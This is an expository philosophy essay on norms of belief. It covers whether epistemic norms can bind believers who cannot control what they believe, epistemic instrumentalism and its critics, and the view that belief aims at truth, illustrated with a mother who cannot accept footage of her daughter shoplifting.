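# Norms of belief for agents with limited control: motivation, ability and guidance

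## What it means for a norm to govern belief

A norm of belief, or epistemic norm, is a standard for what people ought to believe, ought not to believe or may believe, from the standpoint of truth, knowledge or evidence. Examples include "Believe only what is true", "Go by the evidence" and "Do not hold contradictory beliefs". Epistemologists have spent much of their effort on which of these norms are correct. They also disagree about whether and how the norms bind people, since people do not simply choose their beliefs and nobody fully lives up to the stricter norms.

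Suppose a mother believes that her daughter has never stolen anything, and then a shop owner shows her surveillance footage of the girl putting things into her bag. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, uses a similar case and concludes, as most people would, that the parent should revise her belief. But suppose this mother can't. She doesn't dispute the footage, but she remains as sure of her daughter as before. Sharon Ryan describes the same predicament with a friend, where affection makes it psychologically impossible to give up the belief in the friend's innocence despite overwhelming evidence of theft. Ryan thinks one ought to give it up anyway.

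The "ought" at issue is perhaps the epistemic one, which concerns only how a belief stands to the truth and to the believer's evidence, rather than what would be best overall. Helton allows that morality might require a mother to believe her child's denial, whatever the camera recorded. The moral obligation would then override the epistemic one, but the epistemic obligation would remain, much as a promise still counts for something when an emergency makes a person break it.

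### Content, source and guidance

Even with morality out of the way, someone who asks about this "ought" may be asking for any of three things.

One question is about the norm's content, meaning what it requires. Must the mother come to believe that her daughter stole, or is it enough that she stops being sure that her daughter didn't? Helton counts holding a belief less firmly, suspending judgement and dropping the belief all as revision, so on her version a mother who merely begins to doubt has done something that counts as the revision the norm requires.

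Or they may want to know the norm's source, meaning what gives it authority over the mother. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* separates "norm-questions" from "source-questions" in this way. Epistemic instrumentalists would say the authority comes from her goals, since she may need the truth to help her daughter. It may instead come from the role beliefs play in a mind, or from the habits and expectations of the people who raised her. It may be a brute fact with no further explanation. Or the norm may have no authority at all, and epistemology may be like etiquette, a set of rules that a person can know and have no reason to follow.

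An answer about a norm's content settles very little about the source of its authority. Côté-Bouchard draws a comparison with ethics. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, yet have no answer for someone who asks why she should do what is right. Someone else can be certain that moral authority comes from God but undecided about which acts are right. Similarly, two neighbours could agree that the mother ought to go by the footage and disagree completely about why. Writers on the subject still conflate the two questions, and Côté-Bouchard identifies several instrumentalists who do.

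The remaining question is whether the norm can guide the mother, by being part of what changes her mind. A belief can match a norm without being guided by it. Suppose that she and her daughter have a furious row that evening about something else, and in her anger she decides that the girl is a thief. Her belief now fits the evidence, but only by luck, because neither the evidence nor any norm about evidence helped produce it. A norm guides someone when it influences what they believe in the right way, and much of the disagreement in this field is about what the right way is. Guidance need not involve reciting a rule to oneself, since people follow the grammar of their own language without being able to state it.

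### Guiding a believer and assessing a belief

A norm can also serve as a standard for judging a belief, whether or not it influenced, or could have influenced, the believer. Eder (2021), in *Explicating the concept of epistemic rationality*, bases her account on this difference. She argues that a theory of rational belief may serve to guide people as they form beliefs or to assess the beliefs they have, and that the two purposes call for different theories. A norm can guide someone only if it appeals to things she has access to and she can, at least in principle, form the belief by following it. A norm can be used to assess her belief without meeting either condition. A university hiring a scientist, for example, wants to know whether her methods lead to true beliefs, even if she cannot tell herself. Eder also borrows David Christensen's example of a student whose beliefs about mathematics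 are often wrong. They may be good beliefs for a student, but they are still worse than a mathematician's on a scale that covers both.

Eder uses "norm" only for standards that guide and calls other standards evaluations. In her terms, "believe all and only truths" is an evaluation. Having such beliefs would be ideal, but nobody can apply that sentence as a rule, because nobody has a list of the truths to check against. Côté-Bouchard uses "norm" for both, which is more convenient when the dispute is over whether a standard that cannot guide is still a real one.

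"Ought" can be used to assess the state something is in or to tell someone what to do. A doctor might tell a patient that he ought to have lower blood pressure, and a repairman might say that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. Both remarks can be true, even though having lower blood pressure and striking the quarter hour are not things anyone does by deciding to. Chrisman (2008), in *Ought to Believe*, takes these examples as his model for belief. Following Wilfrid Sellars, he calls such standards rules of criticism, which apply to the states that things are in, and contrasts them with rules of action, which apply to what people do. For Chrisman, "The mother ought to believe that her daughter took the things" is a rule of criticism. Rules of criticism are still connected to action, since if a clock ought to strike, then somebody ought, where possible, to see to it that it does.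 So the mother's "ought" may place some demand on the people around her. Helton, who describes a norm as "a measuring tape, not a whip", also thinks that norms of rationality need not guide.

A norm that only measures beliefs, as a tape measures length, leaves open why anyone should care about the result. In *Evading the Doxastic Puzzle by Deflating Epistemic Normativity*, Oliveira distinguishes calling a guest polite from telling a friend to be faithful to his partner. The first remark scores the guest by a standard the speaker happens to accept. The second means that the matter is settled and the friend has to be faithful. We can easily say that the mother's belief scores badly, but whether she has to do anything about it is a further question, which brings us back to the source of the norm.

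### Belief, credence and the list of demands

The mother either believes that her daughter is innocent, disbelieves it, or suspends judgement. That is belief in the all-or-nothing sense. She also has some degree of confidence, and philosophers call this a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will rain tomorrow, with a credence of 1 in the sum and 0.85 in the rain. Some norms apply to belief and some to credence. The ones that matter most in these disputes are:

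- Believe only truths. This is the truth norm, and a stronger version of it adds that one should believe all of them.
- Follow the evidence.
- Be consistent, so that no belief contradicts another. A stricter version, closure, also requires believing whatever follows logically from what one believes.
- Obey the laws of probability. A credence of 0.02 that the daughter stole has to go with a credence of 0.98 that she did not, and every truth of logic gets a credence of 1.
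- Update on new evidence by conditionalisation. The new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in that claim on the supposition that the evidence is true.

Many philosophers hold that the truth norm is part of what belief is, which gives it a special standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* observes that a person who imagines that snow is black has made no mistake, but that there is something wrong with the belief that snow is black. W. K. Clifford gave the classic statement of the evidence norm in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, is a shipowner who believes without good grounds that his ship is sound. The ship sinks, but Clifford insists that the owner would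 have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

A belief can therefore meet one of the two norms and break the other, as the mother's case also shows. Suppose the girl on the footage is a stranger who looks just like her daughter. The mother's stubborn belief is then true, so it meets the truth norm, but it still breaks the evidence norm. If she had believed the footage, her belief would have met the evidence norm and broken the truth norm.

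Conditionalisation is easiest to see with numbers, here invented ones. Before the visit to the shop, the mother's credence that her daughter stole something there that day is 0.02. If the daughter did steal, the chance of footage like this is 0.9. If she did not, it is 0.005, to allow for a lookalike. The new credence should be

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.018 ÷ 0.0229 ≈ 0.79.

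The norm requires her to go from being almost certain of innocence to thinking guilt probable but far from certain. For anyone who starts with exact credences, it also determines the exact new credence.

Perhaps no human being satisfies the ideal requirements of epistemic rationality, such as logical omniscience, infinitely precise credences, immediate updating and never losing any evidence. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes imagines having a large and complicated body of evidence that makes rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745 likely. The best he can do is judge that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8. He also considers a provable theorem that nobody has proved yet. A thinker without limits would believe it at once, but Hughes suspends judgement. He takes himself to be rational in both cases, and it is hard to disagree. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, nevertheless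 defends the study of ideal requirements.

People fall short of norms of belief mostly for ordinary reasons. They forget evidence, lack time for all the reasoning there is to do, have biases, and jump to conclusions. They may even form beliefs before weighing the evidence, since Eric Mandelbaum has argued that people by default believe whatever they entertain, with or without support. Helton, who reports this argument, is not certain that it is right. Some of the shortfall is not specific to humans. An assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a mathematical theory is *coherent* if it gives every theorem 1 and every contradiction 0 and respects the logical relations among the rest. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), no computable assignment is coherent, so a bigger brain would not be enough to achieve coherence, although a program can produce a series of assignments that reaches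 it in the limit.

The mother, by contrast, can understand the footage and could easily do the sum above, but she cannot be persuaded. Hughes would be glad to believe the truth about his theorem but has no way of working it out. An account of norms of belief has to deal with both cases.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

William Alston argued in 1988 that people lack the control over their beliefs that duties to believe would require, and most of the later discussion starts from him. Oliveira restates the problem as an inconsistent set of claims: people sometimes ought to have a certain belief, nobody ought to do what is outside their control, and beliefs are always outside it. Bondy (2015), in *Epistemic Deontologism and Strong Doxastic Voluntarism*, has a very similar trio. But the trouble does not depend on whether people can believe at will. Côté-Bouchard (2019), in *"Ought" implies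 "can" against epistemic deontologism*, argues that the conflict between "ought" and "can" arises for beliefs even without that premise, and neither the mother nor Hughes is short of willpower. A wider version covers all these cases:

1. There are genuine norms of belief, and they bind ordinary believers.
2. A genuine norm must be one that its subjects can be moved by and can follow.
3. People often cannot be moved by these norms, or cannot follow them.

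Each of the three claims looks plausible alone. People criticize each other by saying "You have no right to assume that", which would be odd if there were no norm to fall short of. It would be just as odd to blame someone who can't read Mandarin for failing to correct a belief by looking at a Mandarin text, to use Helton's example. And there is plenty of evidence that people often fall short because they can't do better. But the claims conflict in the mother's case. If the evidence norm binds her, and norms bind only people they can move, then the norm can move her, which the case rules out.

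The three claims conflict only if "can" means the same thing throughout, and several of the ways to avoid the conflict involve arguing that it doesn't. David Lewis pointed out that he could speak Finnish in the sense that he had the larynx and nervous system for it, unlike an ape, but not in the sense needed to work as an interpreter in Helsinki.

Some philosophers, including Ryan, reject the claim that people cannot follow the norms. Kearl, in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, holds that people control their beliefs through their responsiveness to reasons and don't need to be able to believe at will. Helton goes further and makes the ability to revise a belief part of what a belief is. On Helton's view, if a person's psychological mechanisms and skills leave her unable to revise a state of mind in the face of strong contrary evidence, that state was never a belief. Love is neither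 a mechanism nor a skill, so if love is the mother's only obstacle to revising her belief, Helton's norm still applies to her.

Others give up the claim that a genuine norm must be one that people can follow. Carr holds that the "ought" of ideal rationality makes no allowance for cognitive limits, and Chrisman's rules of criticism do not presuppose control. A few writers, including Ernest Sosa on Oliveira's reading, give up genuine "oughts" for belief and keep only the evaluation of beliefs. Eder and Oliveira instead distinguish standards for assessment from rules for guidance, so that a standard can still apply where a rule would fail to guide.

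Other philosophers trace the norms to something that already moves believers, such as their goals, the function of belief, norms they have internalised, or the motives of inquiry. They tend to hold that a norm must be able to move the people it governs, so they may recognise fewer norms. Helton, who holds none of these views about the source of the norms, shows how this requirement can rule a norm out. She says that if Mandelbaum is right about how beliefs form, "form beliefs only on good evidence" is a pseudo-norm because people cannot comply with it, while the norm of revising beliefs afterwards survives because people can.

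## Norms that come from the believer's goals

A woman who wants to catch the last train has an obvious reason to go by this year's timetable rather than last year's. Epistemic instrumentalists think that norms of belief in general get their authority in a similar way, from the believer's goals.

The best argument for instrumentalism is that it explains why anyone should care about these norms. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, observes that if you tell me my belief is unjustified, you give me a reason to drop it, and he asks where that reason comes from. His answer is that it comes from my desires, because wanting something is already a reason to care about the means to it. On this account, "Follow the evidence" has the same kind of authority as "Leave now if you want to catch the train", which philosophers call a hypothetical imperative. W. V. Quine, who compared the study of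 norms of belief to engineering, called it "the technology of truth-seeking". The meaning of the word "justified" can't supply the reason. If it just means "good, and produced in a way that tends to yield truths", then such beliefs are good by definition. But Stephen Stich imagined a foreign culture whose words of approval pick out quite different beliefs, and knowing what both sets of words mean would help nobody decide which beliefs to have.

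### A desire for truth, or any desire at all

Truth is the obvious goal to start with. Richard Foley, for instance, took the epistemic goal to be now believing what is true and now not believing what is false. Following the evidence is the best way people have to achieve it, so anyone with that goal has a reason to follow the evidence.

Some people may not have the goal of believing the truth. Kornblith thinks human beings are too varied for any particular goal to be universal, and if a norm binds only those who want the truth, everyone else can ignore it. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip doubts that even ordinary, curious people want the truth as such. He argues that if he wanted it, he would have a reason to gather evidence about how many unicycles there are in Mexico City, and he doesn't have even a weak reason to do so.

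Kornblith therefore tries to derive the same norms from any set of desires. He is again arguing against Stich, who proposed judging a person's cognitive system (all the ways she forms and revises beliefs) by how well it promotes the things she values for their own sake, such as health, happiness or her children's well-being. On this view, truth counts only if she values it. Kornblith replies with the case of someone who cares only about happiness and has to choose between two toasters.

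1. To choose well, she has to work out what would follow from buying each toaster, how much she values each result, and which total is higher.
2. The comparison is of use to her only if these beliefs are accurate and she does the sum correctly.
3. Suppose she has adopted a cognitive system that gives her whatever beliefs make her happiest. She will then arrive at the consequences she would be happiest to expect, and at the values she would be happiest to think she has.
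4. So she will not find out which toaster would actually make her happier.
5. The same holds for anything else a person might want, and everyone wants something. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep a cognitive system that is good at reaching the truth, including people who have no interest in truth.

She couldn't discover her mistake by reviewing the system either, since she would have to use the system to review it. Kornblith's norms are still hypothetical, but everybody satisfies their condition. He doesn't claim that accuracy is all that matters, because a perfectly accurate system that took too long to reach an answer would be of little use. He doesn't see how to make sense of a stronger kind of authority that would bind people regardless of their desires, though he isn't hostile to the idea.

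McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, accepts that Kornblith's argument gives everyone a practical reason to want true beliefs, but objects to his assumption that the system Stich recommends would produce mostly false ones. False beliefs about oncoming cars and steep drops rarely get people what they want, as Kornblith should agree. The system that best served someone's goals might give her accurate beliefs about cars and toasters and comforting ones about her own merits, politics or religion. Kornblith hasn't shown that people have more reason to want a truthful system than this mixed one.

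The answer then depends on whether people could maintain a mixed system, which McGrath treats as an empirical question. It would probably be hard, because anyone who allowed herself comforting beliefs only where they did no harm would need accurate beliefs about where that was. If her daughter is stealing, the mother who cannot accept the shop's footage needs to know it in order to help, even though she might seem a good candidate for a comforting falsehood.

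### Truths that serve no goal

Thomas Kelly published the most widely discussed objection to instrumentalism in 2003. He has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and a true belief about it would not help any of his goals, nor would a false one hurt them. Yet if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, as strong as if he had been looking for the answer.

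Kelly's example of a film is harder still for instrumentalists. Suppose that Kelly has not seen a film and would rather not know how it ends, but someone reliable tells him the ending. He now has an excellent reason to believe that the film ends that way, although believing it serves none of his goals and defeats one of them.

Perhaps the filmgoer does want the truth about the ending but wants the suspense more. Selim Berker's 2011 Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, allows that this reply might work for the film example. But it doesn't work for the example of Russell's left-handedness, where there is no competing goal to outweigh the desire for truth.

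Kelly's objection rests on a judgement about cases that non-philosophers may not share. *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, by Müller and Díaz, reports two surveys of laypeople. In one of the stories, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the state drink of Delaware is milk, which is irrelevant to her life. Participants generally agreed with Kelly that people in such cases ought to believe what the evidence shows. Many, however, found it hard to accept that nothing the person cares about was at stake. This weakens the result as evidence against instrumentalism, since participants who suspect that the fact might matter to Nancy are not judging the case Kelly described.

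Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts what Kelly treats as absurd. He thinks true beliefs are often valuable, but only for moral, personal or aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases, and Papineau finds it personally valuable to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. Neither example requires a special kind of normativity for belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special kind for cars. When no such value is at stake, as with the number of blades of grass on his lawn, he thinks there is nothing wrong with believing falsely.

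Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test for it. His false belief spares him a great deal of distress and makes no practical difference to anybody. Papineau says that John "has done nothing wrong at all". People who disagree need to explain how heavily the epistemic fault weighs against the distress he avoids. If they can't, Papineau doubts that the fault bears on what John ought to do.

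We would still call John's belief unjustified, and Papineau agrees that it is. He compares "unjustified" with "best" in chess. Moving the queen may be your best move, but if you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset to lose, it doesn't follow that you ought to move it.

John's case is easier for Papineau than Kelly's cases, because John only avoids evidence, while Kelly already has it. Papineau grants that people can't help responding to evidence they already have. He thinks evolution built this habit into us because it generally leads to successful action, and he compares it to blinking. Someone who could win a bet by keeping his eyes open may still blink, but that doesn't mean he ought to. So on Papineau's view, Kelly will believe the spoiler, but would have done nothing wrong if he had somehow managed not to. Papineau often appears in lists of instrumentalists,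 but he ties these prescriptions to what is valuable, whether or not the believer has adopted it as a goal.

### Finding a goal, or doing without one

Most instrumentalists would rather keep the reason to believe and find a goal that explains it. One idea is that almost any goal brings with it a standing goal of accuracy. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) compares accuracy to health. A person who never thinks about her health still has reasons to look after it, because good health helps with careers, love affairs and dancing. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal, meaning one that helps with many others, and he thinks conforming to norms of belief is another. It helps people find food, keep their friends' trust and stay in practice for when the stakes are high. Even knowing Delaware's state drink might one day help someone win a million-dollar quiz. Mark Schroeder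 had argued similarly that an error about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead to other errors, and eventually to trouble buying shoes.

This explains why such reasons seem much steadier than a passing wish to go for a walk. It doesn't explain why they would be strong in every case. The remote chance of appearing on a quiz show gives Nancy some reason to believe her friend, but hardly one as strong as the evidence seems to provide. Willoughby gives up the claim that norms of belief always have force. Given his view, that seems right, though it concedes to Kelly the cases in which Kelly stipulates that no goal is served.

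Another idea is that what people ought to believe depends on the goals they should have. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, hold that a reason to pursue an aim also gives you a reason to take the means to it. If you are thinking of giving your niece a rubber duck, you have a reason to find out whether it contains harmful chemicals, and evidence that it does is then a reason to believe so. The strength of this reason depends on how much reason you have to settle the question and on how probable the evidence makes the answer. Michelle Dyke appeals instead to the goals of a believer's social group. In surveys by Müller and Díaz, people's judgements fitted the appeal to goals one should have particularly well. But the surveys tested whether people who say that someone ought to believe something also tend to say that believing it serves such a goal. People might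 well say that the belief serves the goal because they already think the person ought to hold it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of a person's reason to believe an answer is the importance of the question to her multiplied by the probability of the answer. Someone with a question of importance 9 and evidence that makes the answer 0.6 probable then has a reason of strength 5.4, and so does someone with a question of importance 6 and evidence that makes the answer 0.9 probable. McGrath objects that the person with the weaker evidence surely has the weaker epistemic reason, however much the question matters to her.

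On questions that nobody has reason to settle, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that evidence only ever permits belief. Nobody is required to believe everything her evidence supports, such as the claim that either the earth is round or Shanghai has an odd number of tables. Worsnip agrees about claims that a person has never considered. Once she is considering one, though, she can no longer lack an attitude to it, since failing to make up her mind would count as suspending judgement. If she has decisive evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City, then believing it is the only option that isn't a mistake.

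A subtler reply to Kelly grants that epistemic reasons exist whatever a person's goals, but holds that they have no bearing on what she ought to do until she has the goal of getting the truth. On this view, someone has an epistemic reason to believe a claim if she would have a genuine reason to believe it if she had the goal of getting the truth about it. Patrick Bondy's 2018 book takes a related view. According to the introduction to Syndicate's symposium on the book, Bondy thinks that the rationality of a belief doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but that whether we ought to have the belief depends on whether we have reason to get to the truth of the matter.

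Worsnip thinks this may be the best form of instrumentalism, but he has a good objection to it. We could as easily define "counter-epistemic" reasons, which would be genuine reasons for anyone whose goal was to believe falsehoods. Nobody thinks we deserve criticism for ignoring those. If epistemic reasons are no different for someone who lacks the goal of believing truths, it is hard to see why we should call them reasons. An instrumentalist could answer that people nearly always have some use for truth and almost never for falsehood, but that is a fact about people's goals, and it doesn't help with the example of Russell's left hand.

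### One false belief for many true ones

Several instrumentalists reply to Kelly that a general policy of following the evidence might serve a person's goals even if following it on one occasion does not. Côté-Bouchard points out that only instrumentalists about the authority of the norms can give this reply. An instrumentalist about content thinks that being epistemically rational consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, so the norm doesn't apply to a person who has no such end, however useful the policy would be to her. Kornblith's appeal to practical goals doesn't help an instrumentalist about content either. It may explain why someone should care about epistemic rationality, but taking the means to a practical goal is not itself epistemic rationality.

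Berker's objection from trade-offs also affects the two kinds of instrumentalism differently. He directed it at theories that rate beliefs by how much they promote epistemic goods such as true belief, and Worsnip adapts it to instrumentalism. An angel offers to let you discern the truth about everything else if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. If rationality requires taking the best means to true beliefs, you should accept, and your belief that 2 + 2 = 5 will be rational. But that belief would plainly be irrational. At most, it makes sense to get yourself to hold one irrational belief for the sake of the true ones. Foley's "now" was meant to avoid this problem, since the other truths arrive later. Worsnip finds this restriction ad hoc, because people who care about truth will spend years on an inquiry that yields it only at the end.

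The angel's deal looks decisive against goal-based accounts of content, but a goal-based account of authority can survive it. Suppose the norm is "Believe only what the evidence supports", and goals only explain why people should care about it. Then the belief that 2 + 2 = 5 breaks the norm and is irrational, but the believer has a goal-based reason to break the norm. Worsnip describes the case in much the same way. Anyone who insists that the evidence still gives her a weighty reason to refuse is repeating Kelly's objection. Kornblith's position is less secure because he also uses desires to support a test of content, which is how well a cognitive system gets at the truth. A system that took the angel's deal would get at more truths than one that refused it, unless he counts only the beliefs that a process produces directly.

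### Reasons that don't wait for a goal

McGrath's main criticism does apply to authority. He distinguishes why people should care about having beliefs that meet the norms from how a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason. He thinks Kornblith partly answers the first question, but that this answer doesn't carry over to particular beliefs.

McGrath uses seatbelts to argue that reasons to believe don't come from a general policy of following the evidence. He has a strong reason to be someone who always wears a seatbelt. But when he moves his car a few feet from the driveway to a quiet street, that policy gives him only a weak reason to buckle up, which mild discomfort could outweigh. If reasons to believe came from a general policy, they should be just as weak, but McGrath gives an example where the reason is conclusive. He thinks his cat is outside, but his wife remarks how cute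 it looks asleep on the bookshelf, and he turns and sees it there. He now has a conclusive reason to change his mind, and if asked for it, he would mention the cat, not the benefits of having true beliefs in general. In another article, McGrath argues that instrumentalists also do a poor job of explaining how people base beliefs on reasons, as when someone sees the pouring rain and concludes that the picnic will be off.

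Worsnip offers a different source for these reasons. Suppose a tiger is about to pounce, and that tigers can smell fear and attack frightened people first. Fear would then serve none of your goals, but the tiger's teeth would still be a good reason to be afraid. Worsnip explains this by saying that fear *fits* a dangerous animal, and he thinks belief fits a well-supported claim in roughly the same sense. If so, reasons for belief are the same kind of reason as those for fear, regret and admiration, none of which instrumentalists can easily explain.

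He also denies that instrumentalism is less mysterious. Instrumentalists explain "When your evidence supports a claim, you have a strong reason to believe it" by appeal to "When believing a claim would further your goals, you have a strong reason to believe it". Both principles have the same form, and Worsnip doesn't see why only the one about evidence should need explaining. Kornblith would presumably reply that everyone is already moved by their own desires. But people are moved by evidence too. Someone who sees good evidence for a claim about the unicycles will normally come to believe the claim without consulting any goal.

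Papineau's blinking example shows the limit of that last point, as Worsnip more or less admits when he says that psychology alone can't settle what we have reason to believe. But the point still removes one of the main attractions of instrumentalism, which was that goals explain how norms move people. The mother has as strong a practical interest in the truth as anyone could, and it doesn't change her belief about her daughter. Her goals can give her a reason to watch the footage again, or to ask someone less fond of the girl to watch it with her, and she can decide to do either.

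## Norms that come from what belief is for

People's goals differ, so Kelly could describe people whose goals give them no reason to believe what their evidence shows. But everyone to whom a norm of belief could apply has beliefs. If belief itself has a purpose, then perhaps just having beliefs makes a person subject to the standard that purpose sets, whatever her goals are.

The idea that beliefs aim at truth goes back to Bernard Williams in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant three fairly modest things: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and someone who says "I believe it's raining" is claiming, in a qualified way, that it is raining. None of these claims implies that belief has a purpose in the way a search does.

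Later philosophers took the remark more literally, because a real aim would explain a great deal. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, rejects the idea but lists its attractions. A belief would be correct when it achieved its aim. Norms of evidence would be instructions for achieving that aim, with the same authority as any other advice on how to get what one wants. Every believer would already be somewhat motivated to follow them, since no one could have beliefs without having the aim.

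### How belief differs from assuming and imagining

J. David Velleman developed the best-known version, which *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) restates and then revises. Believing, assuming and imagining a claim are all ways of treating it as true. Velleman thinks that we can't tell these states apart by what they lead people to do. A skater who believes that the ice is thin stays off it, and so does one who only assumes so to be safe. He distinguishes the states by what makes people take them up and drop them. We adopt an assumption because it is useful and drop it when it stops being useful, whereas we form and abandon beliefs in response to evidence and reasoning. In Velleman's phrase, belief is regulated for truth.

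Sometimes a person deliberately regulates her own beliefs for truth, as a juror does when she sets out to accept that the defendant is guilty only if he is. Most beliefs arise without any such intention, as when perception leads someone to believe that a bus is approaching. Velleman therefore allowed that a belief can also aim at truth when it is regulated by cognitive mechanisms that track the truth.

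Some philosophers dispute the claim that belief and imagination play the same role in action. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, argues that belief has its own role because people's beliefs determine whether and when they act on what they imagine. A child pretending to be a horse gallops round the garden only because she believes that this is a good time and place to play. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief*, objects that "behaving as if it were true" is too loose a description to pick out a single role that belief and imagination could share. They may well be right, but this makes little difference to the norms, since belief could have its own role in action and still be regulated for truth.

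A more important question is whether a norm follows from the fact that belief is regulated for truth. If people always believed things on purpose, the norm would follow easily. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen compares believing with concealing. Someone who hides a present aims to keep it from being found, and if it is found, she has failed by a standard that comes with hiding things. A standard doesn't follow so easily from a mechanism. A thermostat may keep an office at 14 degrees, but it doesn't follow that the office ought to be at 14 degrees. Velleman once held that if a truth-tracking mechanism regulates a state, the state is correct only if true, but he gave this up after objections from Nishi Shah. On their joint view, the standard is a separate part of the concept of belief. Calling a state a belief means saying that it is regulated for truth to some extent, and also holding it to the standard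 of being correct if and only if it is true.

### Deciding whether to believe something

Shah and Velleman add the standard mainly because of what happens when people wonder what to believe. When an American president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener may ask, "Should I believe that?" She can only answer by asking whether Iraq is harbouring them. Shah and Velleman call this transparency: the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. This doesn't happen with assuming, since an engineer may have good reason to assume that a bridge will carry twice the expected traffic even though she knows it won't. Pascal argued that belief in God was a good bet, but even he recognised that people who accepted his argument would still have to take steps to bring the belief about.

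Shah argued that regulation for truth can't explain transparency by itself, whether that regulation is weak or strong. If it is weak, a state can be a belief as long as evidence has some influence on it. This allows for wishful beliefs, such as the mother's belief that her daughter is innocent. But a person deciding what to believe could then weigh the comfort of a belief alongside the evidence, which leaves transparency unexplained. If the regulation is strong, only considerations bearing on truth can influence a belief. This explains why comfort doesn't count when we deliberate, but it wrongly implies that wishful thinking never produces beliefs.

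Shah and Velleman accept weak regulation and use the standard of correctness to explain why truth governs deliberation about what to believe. Someone who asks whether to *believe* a claim is using the concept of belief, so she is holding her answer to the standard of truth. Wishful thinking influences people when they aren't asking this question. Toddlers and animals never ask it, and they can have beliefs without having the concept of belief.

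According to Sullivan-Bissett's *Aims and Exclusivity*, Steglich-Petersen defends the aim by arguing that it consists in a person's own intentions when she deliberates and in truth-regulated mechanisms when she doesn't. Someone who is deliberating intends to believe a claim only if it is true, so whether the claim is comforting is irrelevant. The mechanisms that work the rest of the time can let wishes influence belief. On this account, truth thus regulates belief strongly in deliberation, where Shah needs it to, and weakly everywhere else.

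He also turned the criticism round, arguing that recognising that a standard applies to you does not guarantee that you will follow it. Cowie and Greenberg develop this point in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity* (2018). People who are depressed or weak-willed often judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If the standard in the concept of belief is what makes deliberators consider only truth, it has to motivate them far more reliably than moral standards do. If it only usually motivates them, then deliberation is only usually transparent, and weak regulation could explain that without any norm.

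Shah and Velleman have a partial answer. On their view, applying the standard to one's own state of mind partly consists in being disposed to follow it and inhibited from following any other. But such a disposition can be overridden. They describe a traveller who reasons her way to the conclusion that her plane won't crash and finds that she still believes it will. The two sides therefore do about equally well at explaining transparency. One adds an intention and the other an accepted norm, each present only in deliberation, and both have to explain why what they add always prevails.

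### An aim that nobody can weigh

Steglich-Petersen's version faces a further difficulty, because people weigh their intentions against other things they want. Owens uses guessing to show what believing would be like if it aimed at truth. Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to guess that you are seven feet tall, and you know you are much shorter. You can say the words, but you can't sincerely make the guess, because guessing involves trying to get the answer right.

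But a guesser also has other purposes, and they affect how much evidence she needs. Suppose a quiz offers a million dollars for stating the world's population to within ten million, and you have no idea. You should guess, because silence wins nothing, and even a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize is worth a thousand dollars on average. You shouldn't *believe* your answer, though, and a prize for believing correctly would not make believing it any more reasonable. If believing had truth as its aim the way guessing does, the prize should lower the amount of evidence a reasonable believer needs.

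If believers' only purpose were to believe a claim only if it is true, they would have nothing to weigh that aim against, but the surest way to achieve it would be to have no beliefs. If believers just cared more than guessers about avoiding error, they would have to care more about one mistake in demography than about a good chance of a million dollars, and Owens thinks no sane person does. If only epistemic aims count, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects, we must be able to separate them from practical ones. Owens doubts that we can, since how much a subject matters depends on people's practical concerns. And if the norms of belief do ignore most of what people care about, we still have to explain why anyone should obey them, which the aim was supposed to do.

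Weighing whether it is time to make up one's mind also fails to produce beliefs. A stamp collector who has checked a Penny Black for long enough can tell herself that it is time to decide, and buy it, but a person following a murder trial can't form an opinion about the verdict by telling herself that she ought to have one by now.

Shah and Velleman don't answer this argument directly, noting only that it raises further questions, such as whether a guess is an act or a state. But they do allow for some weighing. If someone already accepts a claim, what is at stake can settle whether she should treat it as a belief or as a hypothesis she is still testing. She may have good reason to stop checking and believe that there is a predator in the shadows, and good reason to treat her proof of a famous conjecture as no more than promising. This is probably the best reply to Owens, but it is limited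 because, by their own account, the stakes can't get anyone to accept a claim in the first place.

Another response is that belief has a purpose that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Hearts are for pumping blood, and nobody weighs this purpose against others. If belief has a purpose in that sense, Owens's argument doesn't apply, because he was attacking the idea that believers have an aim in the ordinary sense. This approach has to explain why anyone should care whether their beliefs fulfil their function.

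### Beliefs as equipment for action

F. P. Ramsey called beliefs the maps by which we steer. Nolfi (2020), in *Epistemically flawless false beliefs*, takes this as an account of what beliefs are for. On this view, beliefs let people predict what different actions would lead to, in many situations and for many ends. A belief is epistemically good to the extent that it is well suited to this job.

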